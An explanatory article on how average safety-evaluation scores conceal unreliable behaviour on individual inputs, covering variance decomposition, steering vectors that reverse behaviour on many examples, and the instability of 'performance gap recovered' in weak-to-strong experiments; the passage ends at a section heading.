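# Average safety scores that hide unreliable behaviour on individual examples

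## What does an average safety score leave out?

Researchers usually test the safety of a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) by giving it a set of inputs, scoring its outputs, and combining the results into one number, called an aggregate score. This might be the share of harmful requests that the model refused, or the average amount by which a new method changed its behaviour. An aggregate score makes it easy to compare two models or methods, but very different patterns of behaviour can produce the same score. A method that helps a little on every input can have the same average as one that helps a lot on most inputs and backfires on the rest.

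### From a model to a headline number

A test runs a model on a set of examples. An example, or item, is one input, such as a question or a harmful request. A language model normally picks each next word at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Testers therefore often collect several outputs, or samples, for each example.

A scoring rule then turns each output into a number. For a multiple-choice question, an answer key is enough. Open-ended outputs have no key, so testers commonly give them to a judge, a second language model that grades each output against written criteria. Finally, testers average the scores over all samples and examples.

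The attack success rate is a common measure in safety research. Testers take a list of harmful requests, apply some trick meant to get around the model's safety training, and have a judge decide whether the model complied. The rate is the share of requests the model complied with. It depends on which requests are on the list, how many attempts each one gets and how strict the judge is. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on rates that nobody can meaningfully compare.

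Each test run produces the items, the test conditions, the model's responses and a score for every response. Together, these are all anyone needs to examine the individual results that the average hides. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), testers routinely discard them once they have the aggregate score.

### Four places where results vary

Results can vary between examples, between samples from one example, between wordings of a prompt, and between training seeds.

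The most familiar kind of variation is between examples. A model may refuse one harmful request and comply with another. The effect of a method can also vary from example to example. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activations to make a behaviour more likely. On several datasets, the vectors made the behaviour less likely for almost half of the inputs.

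A model's responses to the same input can vary because it samples words at random. For a behaviour that either happens or does not, the natural quantity to measure is the per-example rate, the probability that a given input produces the behaviour on any one run.

Wording matters because users will phrase things differently from the testers. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added typos, stray spaces and paraphrases to benchmark questions without changing the right answers. For some models, up to half of the variance in correctness came from differences between versions of the same question. That figure is an upper bound because they ran each version only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from sampling randomness. The questions tested knowledge, reasoning and coding rather than safety.

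A seed is the number that starts a random number generator and so fixes the random choices that follow. A sampling seed fixes the choice of words in one output, while a training seed fixes random choices made while the model is learning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with identical data and settings, changing only the training seed, which set the data order and some of the starting weights. The resulting variation was roughly twice the error bar that researchers usually quote. Anyone who compares two training recipes by scoring one model from each is assuming that a second run of the same recipe would give the same score.

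These four sources all concern the model under test. The scoring rule can also add variation, and in safety work it can be the larger problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges grade 141 model responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Adding more examples does little to reduce the variation between judges, because a lenient judge will grade the new examples leniently too.

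### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. For examples and samples it splits exactly into two parts. Write $X$ for an example picked at random from the test set and $Y$ for the score of one sampled output on it. The law of total variance states that

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_X\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big].$$

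Here $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ is the average score on one example over many samples. The between-example part, $\operatorname{Var}_X(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])$, measures how much these averages differ across examples. The within-example part, $\mathbb{E}_X[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)]$, measures how much the score varies, on average, across repeated samples on the same example.

Suppose two models each comply with harmful requests 10% of the time, on a test of 100 requests. Model A has a 10% chance of complying with each request, while model B always complies with the same ten and never with the rest. The total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both, but it lies entirely within examples for model A and entirely between examples for model B. A tester who takes one sample per request will see about ten failures from either model and cannot tell them apart. A second run separates them, because model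 B fails on the same ten requests again while model A mostly fails on new ones. Model B's developers can look for what the ten requests have in common. Model A has no such fixed set of failures to study, and a user who keeps repeating any request will eventually get it to comply.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary that the US standards agency published in February 2026, contains a real example. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, answering questions about small data tables and classifying logical arguments as valid or invalid. On the table task, the models' performance varied less across repeated attempts at the same question, but more from one question to another, than it did on the logic task.

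The split also determines what repeated sampling can achieve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of an average over $n$ independently chosen examples. With $K$ samples on each, it becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}_X\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_X\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}{K}\right).$$

Drawing more samples per example shrinks only the within-example part of the variance. In Miller's illustration, the per-example rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the between-example part is 1/12 and the within-example part is 1/6. Even unlimited resampling would then remove at most two thirds of the total variance.

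Testers sometimes set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to zero as a shortcut. The model then gives its most probable answer every time, and the within-example variance disappears. But in a true/false version of the same illustration, Miller shows that the between-example variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, because every rate gets rounded to 0 or 1, so an input with a 40% chance of a bad answer looks perfectly safe.

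A related mistake is to run the whole test several times on the same examples and report the spread of the averages as the error bar. That spread reflects only the variation between runs, and leaves out how much the average might change with another, equally good set of examples. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, for reporting confidence intervals this way.

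The same arithmetic applies to other nested sources of variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) used 43 seeds for pretraining (the long first stage of training) and fine-tuned each resulting model, in a shorter second stage, with ten further seeds. Differences between pretraining seeds accounted for about 74% of the variance in how well the final models generalised, so repeating only the fine-tuning would have missed most of that variance.

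### Standard deviation and standard error

Two statistics often appear beside a mean, and readers easily confuse them. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far individual examples lie from the mean. The standard error measures how precisely the test has located the mean itself. For $n$ independent examples,

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

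Suppose we test an intervention on 100 inputs. The per-example effect is the change it makes to the measured behaviour on one input, with positive numbers for the intended direction. The effect is +2 on 60 inputs and −1 on the other 40, so the mean effect is (60 × 2 − 40 × 1) / 100 = +0.8. Sixty inputs lie 1.2 above that mean and forty lie 1.8 below it, so the variance is 0.6 × 1.44 + 0.4 × 3.24 = 2.16 and the standard deviation is about 1.47. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 100 gives a standard error of about 0.15.

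The mean is more than five standard errors above zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1. A researcher would be right to report a clearly positive average effect, even though the intervention made things worse on 40% of the inputs.

A bigger test makes the average look more precise without making the behaviour more reliable. With 10,000 inputs in the same proportions, the standard error falls tenfold to about 0.015, but the standard deviation stays at 1.47 and the number of reversed inputs grows from 40 to 4,000. In *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, Motulsky (2014) warned pharmacologists that the standard error is tiny in a large sample even when the values vary a lot, so readers may mistake short error bars for low variability. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, writes that many authors choose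 the standard error to make their data look less variable.

Nor does the standard deviation settle how many inputs went the wrong way. Here are three made-up interventions with nearly the same mean:

| Effect on 100 inputs | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | Inputs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 on all 100 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 on 60, −1 on 40 | 0.80 | 1.47 | 0.15 | 40 |
| +3.5 on 23, no change on 77 | 0.81 | 1.47 | 0.15 | 0 |

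A reader given only the mean and standard deviation could not tell the intervention that reverses 40 inputs from the one that reverses none.

This arithmetic treats the effect on each input as exact. Real measurements come from sampled outputs, so a reading of −1 on one input may be due to chance and disappear on a second try. Heterogeneity means true differences between examples, not differences caused by measurement noise. Telling the two apart requires repeated measurements or a statistical model.

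### Why the spread matters for safety

For many purposes, the average is close to what people want to know. If a model helps with thousands of routine tasks and its failures are about equally serious, its average success rate is a fair guide to its usefulness. The average is also a fair guide to small harms that add up across users.

A method for preventing a dangerous behaviour may have to work on every input, in which case a 40% reversal rate is a failure whatever the average. People who want to misuse a model also look for inputs that produce the behaviour they want, so an average that gives every test example equal weight is a poor guide to what they will find.

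Harm can be concentrated in a few cases even without an attacker. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe that a mean success rate does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Nor does it distinguish a formatting error from the deletion of files. They combine several measures of reliability into an overall score but leave safety out because violations are rare and extreme. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time could still cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. For comparison, they cite US aviation regulators' target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

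Rabanser and colleagues' separate safety score still involves averaging. It multiplies the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations, then subtracts the result from one. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a grave one. An agent that commits a grave violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor one in 4% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also define frequency and severity as separate measures, which a reader needs to tell these two agents apart.

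Official guidance has begun to address this problem. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to use mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. The network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls summary statistics such as the mean "insufficient on their own" and asks testers to keep full records of inputs and outputs. But the document mostly covers capability tests, and it excludes adversarial testing and tests of how a model tends to behave, which make up much of safety research.

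## Why does a steering vector that works on average reverse the behaviour on some inputs?

A steering vector changes a model's internal activations in the same way on every input. The change needed to produce a behaviour can differ between inputs, so the same vector may make the behaviour more likely on most inputs and less likely on the rest, while the average effect stays positive. Most of the evidence for this comes from one method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), and from multiple-choice questions, where the effect on each input is easy to measure.

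### How contrastive activation addition works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, and updates that list in a series of layers. Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model that appears in many of these studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced CAA in 2023. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, illustrates it with short-sightedness:

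1. Collect questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For example, would the model prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week?
2. Run the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the short-sighted answer already filled in and once with the other letter. Record the activations at that letter in one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, and average the differences over all the questions. This average is the steering vector.
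4. When the model answers new questions, add the vector, times a multiplier, to its activations in the same layer.

In symbols, with $a(x_i, y_i^+)$ and $a(x_i, y_i^-)$ for the two sets of activations on question $x_i$,

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\big], \qquad a \;\to\; a + \lambda v.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative multiplier steers the model away from the behaviour. The subtraction removes what the two runs have in common, such as the topic of the question, and the averaging should cancel out the quirks of single questions, such as which letter labels the answer. If the short-sighted answer were always B, the vector might represent little more than "choose B", so researchers shuffle the letters.

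### Measuring the effect on one input

A model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. Tan and colleagues define the model's propensity on one question as the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer:

$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-).$$

At a propensity of zero, the two answers are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of the behaviour by about 2.7. Tan and colleagues measure the propensity at seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, fit a straight line through the results, and call its slope steerability. A slope of 2 means that raising the multiplier by one adds 2 to the propensity. An example with a negative slope is anti-steerable, meaning the vector moves its propensity opposite to the intended direction.

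The seven multipliers add up to zero and their squares add up to 7, so the slope for example $i$ is simply

$$s_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7} \lambda_k\, m_i(\lambda_k).$$

This formula only multiplies by constants and adds, so the slope fitted to a dataset's average propensities equals the average of the slopes for individual examples. Anti-steerable examples therefore cancel out steerable ones in the dataset's overall steerability.

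An example can be anti-steerable even if the model's answer stays the same. If steering lowers the propensity from 5 to 4, the model still favours the behaviour, but less strongly. The share of anti-steerable examples therefore includes every example that steering pushes in the wrong direction, however slightly. Random sampling does not affect this share, because researchers read the logits directly, but rewording a question might change the sign of steering's effect on it.

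### Almost half the inputs on some datasets

Earlier work on steering mostly reported aggregate behaviour. Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs in 40 datasets, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Most of the datasets came from a collection of questions that a language model had written to test personality, political and religious views, and attitudes relevant to AI risk. A typical dataset had 1,000 questions. They used 40% of each dataset to build the steering vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test it.

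Steerability varied widely within every dataset and was negative for some inputs, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. On questions about whether the model would accept a new, equally harmless goal, most examples were close to a high median. On questions about short-sighted rewards, the examples formed two clusters far from the median, so the median was typical of few inputs. In some datasets, one of the clusters was below zero, and in several, almost half of the inputs had negative steerability.

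A badly chosen layer is unlikely to explain the weak results. Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers for the worst datasets and found the same best layer for almost all of them. Mostly the same datasets were also easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. This suggests that the weak results come more from the behaviours and the questions than from any one model.

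### The position of the answer

Tan and colleagues then checked whether superficial features predicted which examples the vector would steer in the wrong direction. Each question offers options A and B, which in many datasets are "Yes" and "No". Steerability depended on which letter and which word marked the behaviour, even though they had balanced the data so that each letter and each word marked it equally often. Steerability was generally higher when "Yes" marked the behaviour. The letter that gave higher steerability varied by dataset. It was B for accepting a new harmless goal and A for the model's awareness of being a language model.

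Balancing makes the letters cancel out in the average difference, but the model may still respond differently to the vector depending on which letter marks the behaviour. Suppose steering adds 0.5 to the slope through the behaviour itself and also shifts the slope by 1.5 in favour of B on every question. The slope is then 2 when B marks the behaviour and −1 when A does. With equal numbers of each, the mean slope is +0.5, but half the examples are anti-steerable and a plot of the slopes has two clusters.

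Developers can already correct a model's general bias toward one answer letter. Those corrections adjust the model's initial preference, so they would not fix a difference in how far steering shifts that preference.

The letter and the word explained much of the variance in steerability on some datasets but left most of it unexplained on others. Tan and colleagues think other biases of this kind may exist. The letter bias was easy to look for because every question had an A and a B. A similar bias in ordinary text, such as one towards a certain tone or opening phrase, would be much harder to spot.

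### When the prompt changes

In practice, people would apply a steering vector under prompts that differ from those used to build it. Tan and colleagues built vectors under a neutral prompt and applied them when the user's message told the model to have or not have the trait. They also tested them when the developer's instructions conflicted with the user's message. Datasets that were easy to steer under the neutral prompt mostly stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the average effect was weaker.

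A vector also tended to transfer better between two prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both, although this correlation was weak. That is awkward for safety work, where the aim is often to change how a model normally behaves.

*Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) tests how changing the prompt affects steering on individual examples, using 13 of the same datasets and the same two models. With the neutral prompt, CAA failed to move 25% of examples in the intended direction on Llama and 17% on Qwen. When the user's message told the model not to have the trait, those shares rose to 30% and 31%, so steering was no longer more reliable on Qwen than on Llama.

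### Two warning signs in the training data

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering is much more reliable on some datasets than on others. They tested CAA on Llama-2-7b-Chat with 36 of the model-written datasets, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. They counted an example as anti-steerable if adding the vector with a multiplier of 1 lowered its propensity. About a third of all examples were anti-steerable, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

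Braun and colleagues looked for better training prompts by varying whether the answer was already filled in, whether the prompt included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. This gave seven usable combinations, because with none of the three features the positive and negative prompts would be identical. All seven had a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. Braun's thesis, which covers these experiments in more detail, reports an anti-steerable share of 29% to 43%, depending on the prompt type.

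The seven vectors for a given behaviour often pointed in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 between prompt types. Datasets that were hard to steer with one prompt type were usually hard to steer with the others, but the effects on individual inputs matched much less well and were sometimes negatively correlated. Changing the training prompt therefore seems to affect which inputs go wrong more than how many do.

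Two properties of the training activations predicted reliability better. One is how closely the difference for each question agrees with the final vector in direction, measured by the average cosine similarity. When the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel out in the average and leave a short vector. Braun measured the cancellation with the ratio

$$M = \frac{\text{average length of the individual differences}}{\text{length of the steering vector}},$$

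which is never less than 1 and equals 1 only if all the differences point the same way. It was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, $M$ would be one divided by the average cosine similarity. A ratio of 2 would then correspond to an angle of about 60 degrees between a typical difference and the vector, and a ratio of 4 to about 76 degrees. So even on the good datasets, the vector is a rough summary of what separates the two answers on any one question.

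The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two classes of activations, those recorded with the behaviour's answer and those recorded with the other one. Braun projected all of them onto the line through the two class averages and calculated

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the two classes along the line and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. If both classes are bell-shaped and equally spread, a $d'$ of 4 leaves about 2% of each class on the wrong side of the midpoint, while a $d'$ of 1 leaves about 31%. Steering moves every activation the same distance along this line. That makes sense when position on the line reliably indicates the behaviour, and much less sense when the classes overlap.

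Across the 36 datasets, closer agreement and clearer separation were both associated with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable examples. A researcher can calculate both measures before steering to identify datasets where it may be unreliable, but they can't be used to identify the individual inputs that will go wrong.

On the less steerable datasets, Braun also found that the two classes hardly overlapped along directions chosen specifically to separate them. But with 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate the classes, even if the labels are meaningless. The small overlap therefore doesn't establish that the model represents these behaviours clearly and that CAA just picks the wrong direction. Testing the directions on questions that weren't used to choose them would be more informative.

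Braun cautions that the link between geometry and reliability is a correlation, and it was measured on one model with multiple-choice questions. A third factor could cause both, such as whether the model represents the behaviour in one consistent way.

### Why one direction can fit a behaviour badly

A little geometry shows how a reversal can happen. For input $i$, let $g_i$ be the direction in activation space that raises the propensity fastest. For a small multiplier, steering changes the propensity by roughly

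$$\Delta m_i \approx \lambda\, g_i \cdot v = \lambda\, \|g_i\|\,\|v\| \cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $g_i$ and the steering vector. The effect is positive if the angle is below 90 degrees and negative if it is above. CAA uses the same $v$ for every input, so it reverses the behaviour wherever $g_i$ points more than 90 degrees away.

The best steering direction might differ between inputs. Tan and colleagues suggest that what people regard as one behaviour may be several behaviours inside the model. Gadgil and colleagues give the example of steering a model towards positive reviews, where praise for a film may involve concepts such as acting and praise for a restaurant may involve flavour. A vector averaged over both kinds of review might not work very well for either.

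Differences in the size of the shift each input needs seem to matter less than differences in its direction. If some questions needed a much larger shift than others, a single multiplier would overshoot on some and undershoot on the rest. But Braun found that the lengths of the individual differences varied to a similar relative degree on steerable and unsteerable datasets, while their directions disagreed more on the unsteerable ones. A more flexible method could apply a different shift to each input, but it would have more to learn from the same few hundred examples and could overfit to them.

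The right layer can differ between inputs too. Gadgil and colleagues prove that this is possible by building a tiny artificial model with four inputs and calculating how steering at each of two layers changes a score for the target behaviour:

| Where the vector is added | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | +2 | −1 | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Layer 2 | −1 | +5 | −1 | +5 | +2.0 |
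| Better layer for each input | +2 | +5 | +2 | +5 | +3.5 |

Anyone who picks the layer with the higher mean will choose layer 2 and reverse the behaviour on half of the inputs.

They chose the numbers in this model by hand, so it can't show how often the problem occurs. In the real models, however, the best layer for a single input was on average 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. Tan and colleagues found that one layer works best across many datasets, but they were measuring average steerability, so there could still be large differences between inputs.

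### Other methods and other models

Reliability can also vary between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. None of these methods was CAA. The results are averages for each model, so they do not show how many inputs had their behaviour reversed.

One of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by favouring words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. The original results covered only the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tried DoLa on ten models, using the best settings they could find for each. Accuracy on one measure of truthfulness rose for two models, from 26% to 32% on the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% on Pythia. It didn't change for five models and fell for three, including a drop from 44% to 39% on Qwen 2 72B.

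They trace this to DoLa's faulty assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually across the layers. In the models they examined, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an early one does little to tell the two answers apart.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress worked examples of a task, such as translating a word or giving its opposite, into a vector. Adding or inserting that vector should make the model perform the task without examples. Results also differed greatly between models here, and several model families did not improve or got worse even after extensive tuning. Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability depends mostly on the dataset may therefore not extend to other steering methods.

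Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied CAA to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, while limiting the damage to the model's other abilities, and then tested those settings on new questions. The average effects on the two sets were 12.5 and 12.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the averages are stable, but not that reversals are absent, because Raj reports only means and the new questions, if drawn from the same mix of inputs, should contain about the same share of anti-steerable ones.

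Raj also had the models write free-text responses to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and a language model judge scored them from 0 to 4. Steering worked as intended for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, with an average score of 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51. For hallucination, meaning made-up facts, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. These differences are small and nobody checked the judge against human graders, but they suggest that a vector that works on multiple-choice questions can fail even on average in free text.

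### Does adapting to each input reduce the reversals?

Several newer methods adjust the steering to each input. Gadgil and colleagues report both the mean and the share of examples steered in the right direction, so readers can tell whether these methods reduce reversals or only raise the average. They find the best layer for each training question, then train a small network to predict the best layer for a new question from its text. They combine this with CAA and with learn-to-steer, in which another small network predicts the steering vector.

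On the multiple-choice questions, averaged over 13 behaviours, the results were:

| Model | Method | Mean steerability | Not steered as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | CAA, fixed layer | 1.26 | 24.6% |
| | CAA, layer chosen per input | 1.50 | 15.4% |
| | Vector and layer chosen per input | 2.36 | 8.2% |
| Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat | CAA, fixed layer | 1.49 | 16.7% |
| | CAA, layer chosen per input | 1.68 | 14.6% |
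| | Vector and layer chosen per input | 2.07 | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | CAA, fixed layer | 0.23 | 47.6% |
| | CAA, layer chosen per input | 0.99 | 21.8% |
| | Vector and layer chosen per input | 0.98 | 20.5% |

Making both the vector and the layer depend on the input cut the share of reversed examples by more than half in every model, but not to zero. The fixed version of CAA did far worse on Qwen3-32B, the newest and largest of the three models, moving almost half of all examples the wrong way. One model is not enough to establish a trend, but this result gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models grow.

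The results on longer answers are less encouraging. Gadgil and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to a good and a bad answer to the same question. Choosing the layer per input often raised mean steerability a great deal but barely changed the reversed share. On truthfulness questions, with learn-to-steer on Llama, the mean rose from 0.89 to 3.18, while the reversed share only fell from 31% to 29%. On safety questions, with the same model and method, the mean rose from slightly negative to +0.33. That mean alone would suggest the method had started to work, but it still made the unsafe answer relatively more likely on 53% of examples.

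The one clear exception was CAA on Qwen3-32B for truthfulness questions, where choosing the layer for each input cut the share of inputs with reversed behaviour from 48% to 23%. On safety questions, the same change lowered that share only from 47% to 45%, although the mean rose fourfold.

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the direction instead of the layer. It groups the training activations into clusters, computes several directions for the same behaviour, and uses whichever best matches the current input. This improved a combined score for truthful and informative answers by an average of 9.9% over the best method with a single fixed direction. The gain supports the idea that one direction is too few, but because it is an average, it could come from fewer reversals or from larger gains on inputs that already responded well.

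Steering harder can degrade the output. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at normal strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. The paper also calls these prompts anti-steerable, though it uses the term to mean resistant to steering, not reversed by it. A multiplier of 8 shifted the logits on almost all of them, but the generated text was often incoherent or off-topic.

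## What does "performance gap recovered" hide in weak-to-strong experiments?

Weak-to-strong experiments test how well a capable model learns a task from a less capable one. Researchers usually report the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model that weak supervision closes. In their steering work, Tan and colleagues could measure an effect for each input and then average those effects, but PGR is a ratio calculated from three average scores. It is unstable when the gap is small, and it doesn't show which answers the strong model gained or lost.

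### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements of their answers. This may stop working once models produce things that people can't check, such as a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the human:

1. Fine-tune a small model on half of a dataset, using the correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor, and its accuracy on test questions is the weak score.
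2. Let the supervisor label the other half, mistakes included, and fine-tune a much larger model on its labels. The accuracy of this student is the weak-to-strong score.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

With $w$ for the weak score, $s$ for the student's score and $c$ for the ceiling,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}.$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student is only as accurate as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it is as accurate as if it had been trained on correct labels. Researchers hope that the large student model can already do the task and only needs the supervisor's labels to identify which task to do, but they worry that it will learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

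### How much the tasks differed

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, turned into yes-or-no questions (median) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
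| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies |

Larger students recovered more of the gap than smaller ones on the language datasets, but less on chess. Results were worst on the third task, predicting human preferences, which is the closest of the three to real safety training because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

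The paper's best-known result is that the confidence reward raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student. The median could be that high even if results were poor on almost half of the datasets. Burns and colleagues note that the confidence reward did little or made results worse in some settings, such as when the two models were close in size. They plot the accuracy for all 22 datasets but replaced the names with numbers for confidentiality, so readers can't tell whether a dataset with poor results was about ethics or film reviews.

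### Small gaps

A one-point error in the student's score changes PGR by one point divided by the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 50 and the ceiling is 90, PGR changes by 1/40, or 0.025. If the supervisor scores 70 and the ceiling is 72, PGR changes by 1/2, so a student that matches the supervisor goes from a PGR of 0 to 0.5 by getting one more question in a hundred right.

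The supervisor's score and the ceiling are also measurements with errors of their own. If the three errors are independent and small compared with the gap, the standard error of PGR is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \text{PGR}^2\,\sigma_c^2 + (1-\text{PGR})^2\,\sigma_w^2}}{c - w},$$

where $\sigma_s$, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ are the standard errors of the three scores. With a standard error of one point on each and a PGR of 0.5, this comes to 0.03 for a gap of 40 points and 0.6 for a gap of 2 points. The second figure is only a rough guide, because with a gap that small the true ceiling might not be above the supervisor at all.

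*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042 for the same student. The error is nearly five times as large on the PGR scale, even though the gap between supervisor and ceiling is fairly wide, at about 21 points. Dividing 0.009 by that gap gives about 0.042, so the published PGR error seems to include only the student's error and to treat the supervisor and ceiling accuracies as exact.

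Sometimes the supervisor beats the ceiling, and the gap is negative. Suppose the supervisor scores 72, the ceiling is 70 and the student scores 69. The student is worse than both, but its PGR is (−3)/(−2) = 1.5. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls PGR invalid here and prints a dash for two of its four datasets with one pair of models. This is sensible, but an average PGR then leaves out the datasets where the ceiling was below the supervisor's score. In the same tables, the ceiling on a set of school maths problems was 7.4% for one strong model and 12.6% for others, so a student with a perfect PGR there would still get about nine in ten problems wrong.

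The gap can also come from very few examples. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) uses a ratio of the same form to study another kind of training, and sets the ceiling by showing the model a full worked solution. The model already solved 684 of 800 problems, so nearly all the room for improvement lay in the other 116. On those, the worked solution raised accuracy by 26.9 points (95% confidence interval 21.3 to 33.0), which is a gap of only about 4 points across all 800 problems. Every training method lowered accuracy, so every ratio was negative. Uncertainty in the gap alone could shift any ratio computed from it by about a fifth in either direction.

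### Averaging over datasets

Suppose an experiment covers two datasets. On one, the gap is 40 points and the student recovers 4, for a PGR of 0.1. On the other, the gap is 2 points and the student recovers 3, for a PGR of 1.5. Across both datasets, the student recovers 7 of 42 points, a pooled ratio of 0.17, but the mean PGR is 0.8, which looks like a near-complete success.

Pooling amounts to weighting each dataset by its gap:

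$$\frac{\sum_i (s_i - w_i)}{\sum_i (c_i - w_i)} = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,\text{PGR}_i}{\sum_i g_i}, \qquad g_i = c_i - w_i.$$

The mean of ratios weights a 2-point gap and a 40-point gap equally, although the PGR for the 2-point gap is twenty times as sensitive to error. The pooled ratio avoids this, but one dataset with a large gap can dominate it. Neither is wrong in itself, since the mean describes a typical dataset and the pooled ratio describes the total accuracy recovered. Burns and colleagues use a median for their language tasks, which is less sensitive to a single extreme ratio. But with only two datasets the median equals the mean, and with more it doesn't show how low the worst ratios are.

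The same choice arises with several supervisors. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* trains one student on labels from three or five weak models, calculates a PGR against each and averages the results. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports PGR for several weak models and concludes that the variation in PGR between them offers no "meaningful insights".

### Which starting point?

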